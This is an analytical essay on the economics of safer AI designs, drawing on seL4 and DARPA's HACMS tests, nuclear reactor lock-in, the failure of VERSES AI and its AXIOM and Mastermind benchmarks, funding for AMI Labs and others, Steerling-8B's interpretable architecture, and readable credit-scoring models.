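DARPA's HACMS programme tested these methods on real vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional hackers broke into the original version so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers.

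The engineers divided the helicopter's mission computer into compartments and used seL4 to keep them apart, rather than trying to verify all the helicopter's software. The camera software and other unverified programs ran inside one compartment, which had no direct connection to the flight computer. Every command had to pass through a small trusted component that checked whether it came from the ground station, so hackers who took over the camera could not use it to control the rest of the helicopter.

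In February 2017 the hackers attacked again, this time while the helicopter was flying in Arizona. They used malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick to take over some subsystems, but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation. DARPA was confident enough in the software to have two test pilots on board. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that hackers at the DEF CON security conference also failed to break into a small drone with software from the programme.

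These tests cannot show that no attack would work. The security analysis for the drone, for example, assumed sound encryption and left out radio jamming. But the same type of team had taken over the helicopter before the changes, so the failure to do it again afterward is fairly strong evidence that the changes made the helicopter more secure.

HACMS also suggests that a company may be able to benefit from a verified component without paying for many experts in formal proof. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source drone before vehicle specialists applied them to the helicopter. Boeing's own engineers did most of the conversion.

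### Why verified software stayed in a niche

seL4 has found users in aerospace, autonomous aircraft and connected devices, but no mainstream desktop or phone operating system has moved its main programs onto it. The price of proof is an obvious reason. At $127 per line, proving the correctness of Android's 5 million lines of Rust would cost $635 million, even if larger programs were no harder to verify per line. The Rust compiler checks almost all of those lines for memory errors automatically. AI that writes proofs could reduce the difference.

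Demand was also limited. Most software buyers cannot tell whether a kernel is correct, and they seldom pay the full cost when hackers steal other people's data. An air force that could lose a helicopter has a much stronger reason to pay for a correct kernel. Even for such a buyer, the compartments help only if the dangerous part of the system can do its job without unrestricted access to the rest.

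### Did nuclear power choose the wrong reactor?

Light-water reactors dominate nuclear power today. They use ordinary water both to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow down neutrons, which sustains the chain reaction. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed more likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that light-water reactors won because of their head start, and were probably not the best design. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and invested heavily in light water. The same naval programme then led development of the country's first large civilian nuclear plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. American subsidies helped sell the design in Europe. In the 1960s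 General Electric and Westinghouse sold utilities complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but the sales gave them experience that no rival could match. By the time other reactors were ready for the market, light water was entrenched. In Arthur's model, the Navy would count as the early adopters that tip the market.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of full power. If a light-water reactor loses its cooling, the fuel can melt within hours, as it did at Fukushima in 2011. A small high-temperature gas-cooled reactor is meant to be safer because its fuel withstands much higher temperatures and its core can cool down without pumps. In 2023 Chinese engineers shut off the active cooling at a commercial-scale plant of this type, and the reactors cooled naturally.

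Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims that light-water reactors blocked alternatives that were both safer and more economical. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer design even after severe accidents.

There is much better evidence that light water reactors had a head start than that a better design lost out because of it. Utilities tried other reactors, often with poor results. Britain built a series of advanced gas-cooled reactors, but the first one it ordered, Dungeness B, took nearly two decades to produce electricity. Fort St. Vrain, a high-temperature gas-cooled plant in Colorado, was out of service for much of its short life. France had developed its own gas-cooled reactors but switched to light water around 1970, largely because it expected lower costs.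 As Cowan could argue, these rivals may have performed badly because nobody had as many years of experience with them as with light water reactors. If so, nobody knows how cheap they would have become with more experience.

Buyers in the 1960s probably didn't pass up a safer reactor, either. Engineers proposed the small, self-cooling type of gas-cooled reactor only around 1980. It is safer partly because it is small, so a utility has to build several to match one large light-water reactor. The gas-cooled reactors available in the 1960s had their own dangers. Many used graphite to slow neutrons, but graphite can burn, and a fire at a British military reactor at Windscale released radioactive material in 1957.

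The lock-in was also incomplete. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water instead of ordinary water, and still relies on them. Builders of light-water reactors also adopted some of the safety features that made the alternatives attractive. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, can cool itself for three days without pumps or operators. This absorption of rival features gave the public part of the benefit without a new type of reactor.

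### Which conditions hold for AI?

| | Rust | Verified kernels | Gas-cooled reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cost | Little loss of speed, and less time in review | About twice the development cost, and slower changes | Uncertain, but early plants often performed poorly |
| Gradual adoption | One component at a time | One verified core can contain unverified programs | A utility had to order a whole plant |
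| Who bore the harm from the older technology | Software makers and their users | Operators in defence, mostly users elsewhere | Largely the public |
| Important early buyers | Mozilla and Google, for their own software | Defence agencies | Governments and state-backed utilities, while the US Navy backed light water |

Rust had all four conditions in its favour and is the only one of the three spreading quickly. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they suggest what to look for in an AI design.

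Gradual adoption is the most promising route. A utility could add a verifier to its existing battery controller, much as Boeing kept the camera software and restricted what it could reach. Developers could also add Bengio's predictor to an ordinary AI agent. Active inference agents and LeCun's planners are harder to introduce gradually because they replace the part that makes the decisions. Nobody can make a language model safer by swapping a tenth of its parameters for verified ones, since the parameters don't divide into components with separate functions.

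Safety has so far been less favourable for general-purpose AI, because the extra work it requires is closer to seL4's than to Rust's. Rust's designers could define a memory error once for every program, but a battery's safety specification has to be written for that battery, and nobody can yet write one for harmful advice. Interpretable models might do better if tracing an answer to named concepts helps engineers fix mistakes faster, as Rust did for Android's developers. Companies would then have a reason to use these models even if they cared little about safety.

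Google could also see within a few years that Rust was working, because it counted memory vulnerabilities every year. Reactor meltdowns are so rare that decades of operation have not settled which design is safest. AI systems make everyday mistakes often enough to count, but the loss of control that worries Bengio may not produce a series of small failures to learn from. A company selling protection against loss of control would then have to persuade buyers with arguments instead of results.

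A utility would bear only part of the harm from a bad controller, and the law can reduce that part further. In 1957 the United States capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, which reduced the financial reward for choosing a safer reactor.

AI developers could be their own first customers for safer AI, as Google was for Rust. They already use AI agents internally and bear the damage when those agents break something. But Google could adopt Rust without replacing the product it sold. A company that scales large models would have to replace its main product to adopt a new general design, so it has more reason to buy a verifier than a rival to its own model.

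The most likely first buyer of verified controllers is a government. ARIA is already paying for research, but the US Navy went further with light-water reactors. It ordered working reactors, and their builders gained experience before most utilities had any. A public grid operator could give the makers of verified controllers a similar start by ordering them for hundreds of batteries, but it would probably have to do so before the industry settled on another kind of controller.

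## How have companies built on alternative designs fared?

VERSES AI never found a customer like the US Navy. The Los Angeles company built its software on active inference, with Karl Friston as chief scientist. It lost $154.5 million between its founding and the end of 2025, and six months later it gave up AI altogether. Outsiders can follow its failure closely because, as a publicly traded company, it had to publish detailed accounts.

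The company's main product, Genius, built cause-and-effect models from a customer's data and used them to make forecasts. The company showcased its research with AXIOM, a program that learns simple video games and is unrelated to the company Axiom Math.

### How AXIOM learns

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe a system without any neural networks. It consists of four statistical models, each of which sorts its data into groups:

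- The first groups the pixels in each frame by colour and position, and treats each group as an object.
- The second sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that whatever AXIOM learns about one ball applies to similar balls.
- The third keeps a library of simple movements, such as falling or sliding left.
- The fourth learns which movement and reward to expect, given an object's type, its nearest neighbour and the player's action.

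Suppose a ball has been moving two units to the right in every frame. AXIOM's library contains a movement that adds 2 to the ball's position, so when the ball is at 10, AXIOM predicts 12. But the ball hits a wall and turns up at 8. AXIOM scores each movement in its library by how probable it makes the new position. In one dimension, a prediction that is wrong by $d$ units scores roughly

$$-1.27 - \frac{d^2}{4}$$

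An error of 1 unit scores about −1.5, and an error of 4 units scores about −5.3. AXIOM adds a new movement to its library if the best score in the library falls below a threshold. If the threshold were −4, for example, AXIOM would treat the small error as noise but add a movement to the left after the large one. It can therefore learn from a single unexpected observation, whereas a neural network usually needs many small adjustments.

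This process would soon fill the models with special cases, so every 500 frames AXIOM tries merging groups in its fourth model and keeps the mergers that improve a score based on its predictions. If it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in three different places, a merger can lead it to predict the same loss anywhere along the bottom.

AXIOM chooses its next move by simulating many possible sequences of actions. It scores them with a version of the expected free energy formula, which favours sequences that should earn points or give it new information about the game.

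Engineers can inspect what AXIOM has learned because its models represent objects by their colour, shape and position. Heins and colleagues mapped where on one game's screen AXIOM predicted it would gain or lose points.

### Ten simple games

The researchers tested AXIOM against two neural-network systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they designed themselves. The games use plain, single-colour shapes, and each system had 10,000 steps to learn each game. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without predicting what will happen next. DreamerV3 learns a world model and practises inside it. The table gives each system's average total reward over ten runs.

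| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or beat both rivals in every game, but it came last in Cross and Drive according to their own figures. In Impact, its lead over DreamerV3 was small compared with the variation between runs. It won by a wide margin in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, while DreamerV3 used 420 million.

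VERSES AI's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’* claims that AXIOM, which learns without a neural network, reached competent play in 3,175 steps on average, compared with 24,207 for DreamerV3, and needed 39 times less computing time. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses’ AXIOM*, ran the two systems again and found a smaller difference in speed. Across the ten games, AXIOM averaged about 475 milliseconds per step and DreamerV3 about 1,027. Combined with the company's step counts, those timings imply that AXIOM needed roughly 16 times less computing time.

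VERSES called this check independent, although one of the three people who prepared it was a research assistant at VERSES. The three did report results unfavourable to the company. DreamerV3 scored higher in Cross, Drive and Impact in their runs.

The choice of games probably matters more than who ran the tests. AXIOM's designers built in the assumptions that objects keep their colour and shape, continue in the same direction until they hit something, and affect only things close to them. The games mostly follow these rules, so AXIOM began with knowledge that BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn within 10,000 steps. Such assumptions can be very useful where they hold, but the test gives little evidence of how AXIOM would perform where they don't.

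VERSES AI first aimed at a harder test, Atari games, and reported promising but "preliminary" results for an earlier agent on Pong and two others. It then moved to its own benchmark, arguing that the Atari games reward tricks instead of understanding. Heins and colleagues left Atari and Minecraft for future work and acknowledged that they had engineered AXIOM's assumptions by hand. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, has since learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

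Neither of the systems compared with AXIOM was a language model, so the results also provide little evidence about competition with OpenAI or Anthropic. VERSES tried to make that comparison with a board game.

### Was the Mastermind test fair?

In Mastermind, one player hides a row of four coloured pegs and the other tries to guess it. With six colours there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ possible codes. After each guess, the first player reveals how many pegs are the right colour in the right place, and how many are the right colour in the wrong place.

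In December 2024, VERSES announced that Genius had beaten o1-preview, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models, at the code-breaking game Mastermind. VERSES AI's *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind* gives the results of 100 games played by each system.

| | Genius | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Codes found within ten guesses | 100% | 71% |
| Average guesses, solved games only | 5.6 | 6.1 |
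| Average time, solved games only | 3.1 seconds | 345 seconds |
| Cost of all 100 games | $0.05 (estimate) | $263 |

These numbers are less impressive when compared with a program from 1976. The computer scientist Donald Knuth showed that a simple procedure always finds the code in five guesses or fewer. It lists all 1,296 codes and starts with two pegs of one colour and two of another, which leaves at most 256 possibilities. After each reply, it crosses out the codes that no longer fit and chooses the guess that will leave the fewest codes in the worst case. Genius opened with the same pattern, red-red-blue-blue, but took more guesses on average than Knuth's method takes in its worst game. The best possible strategy averages 4.34 guesses.

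VERSES had therefore shown that a specialised program could beat a general one at a specialised task. A business with a problem like Mastermind would need neither product, because a programmer could solve it with a few dozen lines of free code. A language model could also write that code, so a fairer comparison would have let o1-preview write and run a program instead of working out every guess in text.

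VERSES AI drew a much broader conclusion in *VERSES Genius™ Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge* (2024), where its chief executive, Gabriel René, called Mastermind an indicative test of the reasoning that fraud detection and financial forecasting require. VERSES soon chose finance as its main market, but financial markets lack Mastermind's fixed rules, perfectly reliable feedback and short list of possible answers.

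### Fourteen months on the market

Genius went on sale in April 2025. VERSES chose to focus on pension funds, insurers and other institutions managing more than $100 million, and said it would expand into robotics and logistics later. VERSES AI's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly filing with the American financial regulator, records how sales were going by the end of the year.

| Last three months of 2025 | |
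|---|---|
| Revenue | $417,932 |
| Revenue from the largest customer | $385,250 |
| Direct cost of serving customers | $292,552 |
| Research and development | $3.32 million |
| Net loss | $5.48 million |
| Cash left on 31 December | $67,954 |

After direct costs, VERSES kept 30 cents of each dollar of revenue. To cover its other operating expenses of $5.53 million, it would have needed about 44 times as much revenue, or 48 customers the size of its largest.

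VERSES was using up $2.73 million a month, so its year-end cash would have lasted about 18 hours. It survived by postponing payments and raising small sums on increasingly bad terms.

One of VERSES's financing deals became less valuable as its share price fell. In November 2025 an investor agreed to pay a nominal 14 million Canadian dollars (CAD) for new shares, but paid only CAD 700,000 upfront. The rest was due in eleven instalments whose size depended on the share price. At a price of CAD 7.75, each instalment would be worth about CAD 1.2 million. By late January the shares were trading at no more than CAD 0.87, so each would be worth at most CAD 136,000 if the payments shrank in proportion. That month VERSES also borrowed $75,000 and then $25,000 from an individual at 15% interest. Together, the loans would have covered little more than a day of its normal spending.

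VERSES AI (2026) announced on 10 February that René and his co-founder, Dan Mapes, had resigned "for personal reasons". David Scott, a board member, became interim chief executive and spent four months looking for new investors, a merger partner or a buyer for the company's assets.

None of these efforts succeeded. On 18 June VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development. The board cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of the product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Friston resigned, and the chief operating officer and chief technology officer resigned after disagreements with the board over unpaid wages and other matters. Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) reports that the company's Canadian exchange suspended trading at the close on 19 June. The shares had last traded at CAD 0.38, while in November VERSES had sold them,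 with warrants attached, for CAD 6.

### Why the pilots did not become revenue

Four months before the end, the company had sounded much more hopeful. In a shareholder webinar on 18 February, VERSES AI (2026) described its work with an asset manager with more than $100 billion under management. It had completed three pilots, or paid trials, for this client in 15 months and was discussing further work. Scott said the relationship had produced recurring revenue since August. But in a filing two days later, VERSES AI classed 92% of the quarter's revenue as pilots and installation work. Subscriptions to Genius brought in only $32,682.

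A pilot is much easier to sell than a lasting contract. A manager can often pay for a pilot from a research budget, and the client can stop when it ends. To rely on the product every day, the client has to connect it to existing software, satisfy its security and compliance staff, and persuade its own experts to change how they work.

The benefit may also be impossible to prove in time. Scott argued that an improvement of one percentage point on a $100 million portfolio would justify a significant investment in better software. It would indeed be worth $1 million a year, but returns also depend on luck. Suppose the gap between a portfolio run with Genius and one run without it typically varies by two points from year to year. Over $T$ years, the uncertainty in the average gap is about $2/\sqrt{T}$ points. A true gain of one point would be twice as large as this uncertainty only after

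$$T = \left(\frac{2 \times 2}{1}\right)^2 = 16 \text{ years}$$

A 15-month trial can show that the software works and that the staff like its explanations. It cannot show that the software earns money.

The asset manager also had to consider whether its supplier would survive. In the filing, VERSES warned of "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business. A large contract might have reassured investors, but a careful client would not sign one until investors had made the company secure. A client that had built its investment process around Genius in February would have had to replace it in June.

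Pilots also take up engineers' time. VERSES earned $685,250 from pilots and related installation work in the last nine months of 2025 and spent $479,675 to deliver that work. Companies that hoped to sell expert systems as software had the same trouble in the 1980s and ended up working as consultants.

### What brought VERSES down?

The immediate cause was a lack of money, but that explains little by itself, since any start-up with few customers runs out of money when investors stop funding it. It is harder to explain why the investors stopped.

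The company's legal troubles are one possible reason. In 2024 an arbitrator ordered a VERSES subsidiary, the founders and a company that Mapes owned to compensate a former contractor. By the end of 2025 VERSES had set aside $9.6 million for the claim, and new investors could reasonably fear that their money would go to the contractor. But VERSES paid only $1,121 of the award in the last nine months of 2025. Legal fees and interest on the award added about $420,000 to its loss in the final quarter of that year, which would still have been over $5 million without them.

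There is also evidence of poor management. VERSES admits in the filing that its controls over public disclosures were not effective. In the last nine months of 2024, it wrote off about $480,000 owed by organisations connected to its founders. In the final quarter of that year, when it had no revenue, it spent $1.25 million on marketing and investor relations. Its plans ranged from logistics to household robots before it settled on finance. A more disciplined company would probably have lasted longer, but at the same level of sales it would still have needed about $33 million a year from investors.

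The role of active inference is harder to judge. It was cheap to run, and the asset manager liked the early results enough to pay for three pilots. But VERSES offered no public evidence that Genius chose better portfolios than existing software. Investors already had explicit probabilistic models, such as the Black–Litterman model, which Goldman Sachs developed around 1990. It combines a manager's forecasts with market data according to how confident the manager is in the forecasts. AXIOM's success also didn't show that Genius worked, since VERSES planned to add AXIOM only in later versions. The board's remark about the state of the product suggests that it was not ready.

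More money could have made up for some of this. VERSES spent $3.3 million on research and development in its last reported quarter of 2025. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly 1,500 times as much on research computing alone. With ten years of secure funding, Friston's team might have extended AXIOM to harder problems, or found that it could not solve them.

VERSES most likely failed because it had too few customers to support itself, and its management and legal problems discouraged investors who might have given it more time. This is moderate evidence that active inference was hard to sell in 2025, but weak evidence about whether the design can work.

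### What investors buy before there is a product

AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 without a plan for early revenue. That would have paid for VERSES's operations for more than 30 years, but AMI will spend it much faster because it trains large neural networks.

People who invest at this stage are buying a small chance of an enormous success. The deal valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money, or $4.53 billion with it. Suppose the company will be worth $100 billion if its design succeeds and nothing if it fails. Investors then break even on average if the chance of success is 4.5%. To earn an average return of 15% a year over ten years, they need a chance of about 18%. Later sales of shares to other investors would raise the required chance further. A lack of customers hardly affects this calculation, because a few pilots would provide little evidence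 of whether LeCun is right.

A famous founder improves the odds in several ways. LeCun can recruit researchers who would ignore an unknown company, and other investors are more likely to invest later because they expect their rivals to do the same. Investors may also recover part of their money if the design fails, since a large developer might buy the company for its staff. Friston is also famous, but as a neuroscientist, whereas LeCun had already helped invent a kind of neural network that the whole industry used.

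Raising the money all at once also matters. A company that needs new funds every six months has to raise money 12 times to survive for six years. Even if each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all 12 succeed is only 28%. VERSES raised money in roughly this way, and potential investors could see every setback in its share price. AMI is private and has enough money to make mistakes out of public view.

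Outsiders can't judge from AMI's funding whether its design works. In 2025, before AMI existed, Meta reported that a robot using V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 65% to 80% of its attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. That was a real advance for a robot in a new setting, but it is far short of the reliability a factory needs. It also does little to support LeCun's claim that such planners are controllable and safe, because that claim depends on accurate predictions. AMI has more funding than VERSES had, but it still has to prove most of the commercial and safety case for its design.

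Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable than people. It raised $1 billion within months, and by April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion. The company had published almost nothing about its methods, so investors were relying almost entirely on Sutskever's record, and outsiders could not tell whether it was building an alternative design or a safer version of the usual one. With no customers, it cannot lose any by putting safety first, but its investors will eventually want their money back.

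The London company Conjecture had a clearer safety idea but much less money. In 2023 it proposed "cognitive emulation", in which a system would solve problems in limited, human-like steps that people could follow. This research didn't bring in money to pay salaries, so the company also developed ordinary products, including a speech-to-text tool. A small company in this position has to divide its engineers between its preferred design and products it can sell now. Conjecture's co-founder Connor Leahy became much better known for campaigning for limits on AI than for selling safer AI.

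### How much can so few cases show?

Of these four companies, only VERSES has clearly ended its attempt. One failure is compatible with almost any success rate, since even if 95% of such companies succeeded, one in 20 would fail. Even ten failures in a row would not settle the matter, because that would still happen about 35% of the time if one company in ten succeeded. Most start-ups fail whatever they sell, so a fair comparison would also need similar companies with ordinary designs.

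VERSES is more useful as an example of how such a company can fail. It had a respected scientist, a readable model and striking benchmark results, but these did not attract enough paying customers. A founder with a similar design can learn from this to choose a test that matters to the buyer, look for a market where results appear within months, and raise enough money to last until they do.

The companies that attract attention are also an unrepresentative sample. Reporters notice a Turing Award winner with a billion dollars in funding, and securities law requires listed companies to publish their losses, but a private start-up that closes after two years may leave almost no public record. Counting only visible companies would therefore make alternative designs look better funded than they usually are and leave out many failures.

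Some successes are just as hard to see. A company that sells factory scheduling or demand forecasts may use an explicit model of the customer's business and earn a steady profit from it. Its customers call it a software supplier, and it has no reason to present itself as a challenger to OpenAI. Other possible successes do not fit the pattern of the four companies above: Guide Labs makes a language model that people can inspect, Harmonic and Axiom Math work on computer-checked mathematics, and LawZero is a non-profit that does not depend on sales.

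## Will customers and regulators pay for a system that can be inspected or tested?

Guide Labs began with $9 million from investors, less than a hundredth of what AMI Labs raised. Its language model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest interpretable-by-design language model available to the public. Steerling-8B is too new to show whether such a model can sell. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and taxi passengers have been paying for AI for longer, and their choices are better evidence of demand than surveys about trust.

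### How Steerling-8B shows its reasons

An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, $h$, from which a final layer computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment. Steerling-8B has an extra step in between. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain, it replaces $h$ with a sum:

$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

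The first sum covers about 33,700 named concepts, such as wildlife or sarcasm. Each $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model detects concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the concept. The second sum does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned during training. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the two sums leave out.

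The final layer only multiplies and adds, so each word's score splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Suppose a user asks about African animals and the model gives "lion" a score of 6. The split might be 3.5 from wildlife, 1 from African geography, 1 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Deleting the wildlife concept at this step would lower the score to 2.5.

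The names come from a separate AI system that labelled the training text. To check them, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most closely associated with 100 of the concepts. People saw a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and mostly noise in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, raters gave the AI's names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The names are therefore good, but some of the concepts are hard for anyone to name.

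A user can see that the model detected wildlife but not how, because most of the computation happens before the readable step. Concepts account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to each score, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. A named concept can also carry hidden information, as when "sports" partly encodes gender. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) points out that models of this kind learn to match their concepts to human labels through a training penalty, so the architecture does not guarantee the match.

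### What the readable step costs

The table gives average benchmark scores for the base models and for the versions trained to follow instructions, which are closer to what a customer would use.

| Model | Basic version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
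| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores 11% below the average of the other base models and 26% below the average of the other instruction-following models. Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's frontier models are far stronger than any of them.

Only part of the gap comes from designing for safety. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens, and the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company also admits to mistakes, including using too little mathematics and code in the main training run. To isolate the effect of the readable step, it trained pairs of smaller models on the same data, one with the step and one without. It concluded that the step reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale up.

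That conclusion is plausible but not yet established. In the smallest models the concept machinery made up 89% of all parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B, so readable models looked unusually bad when small and seemed to improve unusually fast as they grew. Steerling-8B also did somewhat worse than forecast from the small models, giving the correct token about 10% less probability on average. Training an identical model without the concepts would settle the question. Making the model readable certainly involved some tradeoff, because Guide Labs kept the unexplained remainder after finding that the model lost too much ability without it.

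The main training run took about 161,000 hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $320,000 at $2 an hour. A small company can afford to try such a design at this size, but competing with a frontier model would cost far more.

In return for the lower scores, a customer gets some control. Guide Labs reports that editing the model's concepts cut the share of dangerous prompts that drew a harmful answer from 80% to 29%. The method includes copying the concept pattern of a refusal onto a harmful request. This is a large improvement without retraining, but a bank or hospital could not accept a product that still gave harmful answers to 29% of such requests. It would also need to know how many harmless requests the method blocks. For changing only the subject of an answer, concept editing has little advantage over a written instruction. On a combined score for relevance and fluency, editing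 reached 1.15 out of 2 after the model had further training, while prompting had reached 1.16 on the earlier version.

Guide Labs launched a product called Clarity in June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview and invited companies to become partners. This is a sensible way to look for customers, but it gives little evidence of how many will pay.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks many buyers have accepted a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that doesn't exist. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model of the first. When the two disagree, some people get the wrong explanation,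 and if they never disagreed, the simpler model could replace the opaque one.

Rudin also argues that opaque models often have no advantage in accuracy. When data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as income and age, many models tend to predict almost equally well, and one of them is likely to be interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out Rudin's conclusion that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

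The explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research, is a good example. It adds up a separate contribution from each column, and sometimes from pairs of columns:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The computer learns each function $f$ from data, and a user can plot it as a curve or a grid. Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at a score of 2.0. One applicant loses 1.6 for missed payments and 0.5 for a short credit history, and gains 0.3 for income. The final score of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance of repayment. If the lender requires 80%, it refuses the loan and can read the two main reasons from the sum.

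Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested this approach on data from 442,067 people in an American health survey. They compared how well ten kinds of model identified people who had had a heart attack. When comparing someone who had had a heart attack with someone who had not, the explainable boosting machine gave the first person a higher risk 84.3% of the time, and the best opaque model did so 84.4% of the time. The explainable model took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while the best opaque one took 19 minutes. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model, since every model scored about 5 points higher when the data included two columns recording things that often result from a heart attack diagnosis, such as a chest scan.

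Results across many tabular datasets are similar. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines had the best average over 40 datasets. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM, an opaque model, led by about 0.14 percentage points. Models small enough to understand at a glance did slightly worse. The newest opaque models for tables may not keep an advantage either. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step of such models so that each prediction became a visible weighted average of known cases, and accuracy on 55 datasets stayed about the same.

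Rudin's argument is much harder to apply to language. *The Standard Interpretable Model* explains that methods such as decision trees and additive models assume the inputs are already concepts people understand. That is true of a column for missed payments but not of the word "bank", whose meaning depends on the words around it. A language model has to build its concepts first, and Steerling-8B still depends on an opaque network for that step. A company therefore cannot cite results from credit tables as evidence that a readable chatbot will match an ordinary one.

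### Lenders have to give reasons

American law creates a market for readable credit models. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific main reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

The best-known supplier, FICO, has for decades used readable scorecards, which add or subtract points for factors such as late payments. Its scores business brought in about $1.2 billion in the year to September 2025, so readable AI can support a large company. But lenders did not choose FICO only because they could read its scores. Much of that revenue reflects lock-in, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, required FICO scores for years. That requirement helped FICO raise its wholesale price for a mortgage score from $3.50 to $4.95 in 2025.

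A 2018 contest run by FICO supported Rudin's view. FICO asked researchers to explain opaque models of credit risk, but Rudin's team submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

Lenders have also bought opaque models. Upstart, which uses machine learning on more than a thousand variables to assess borrowers for banks and credit unions, had revenue of $637 million in 2024. It still has to give reasons for refusals. Zest AI, another supplier, trains a model first and then calculates how much each factor contributed to a decision. Equifax took a middle course by restricting a neural network so that each factor can push the score in only one direction, which makes the reasons easier to derive.

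These added explanations can be inaccurate. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two popular methods on their explainable boosting machine, where they already knew the true importance of each factor. KernelSHAP ranked about 93% of pairs of factors correctly using 500 cases. LIME ranked about 81% correctly and identified only around six of the ten most important factors. The test measured overall importance, so it does not give the error rate for refusal letters, which have to explain one person's result.

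*Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) describes a more troubling test, in which researchers scrambled the last layer of an image model and fifteen explanation methods still produced plausible pictures of the parts of an image the model was supposedly using. Adebayo heads Guide Labs and has a product to sell, but anyone who relies on an explanation method has a real problem if it produces convincing explanations for a broken model.

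A slightly wrong explanation may cost the lender almost nothing, though. The rejected applicant bears most of the harm and can seldom check the explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey of organisations that often used explanations only internally, to find faults. A rough explanation may be good enough for that. Exact reasons would become much more valuable if regulators tested whether the stated reasons were true and fined lenders for errors.

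Some repairs also work on opaque models. In the heart attack study, the readable model identified 75% of the women who had had a heart attack and 89% of the men. Editing its curves and adjusting the scores for each sex reduced the average gap from 13 percentage points to one. Setting separate thresholds for men and women did the same for an opaque model. The advantage of the readable model was that researchers could see how sex affected the result through age, general health and smoking.

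### Insurance companies buy readable prices

Insurers provide stronger evidence that buyers will pay for readability itself. In many American states, they have to file their prices with a regulator and justify the factors behind them. Actuaries therefore rely heavily on generalised linear models, which assign each factor a number the regulator can examine.

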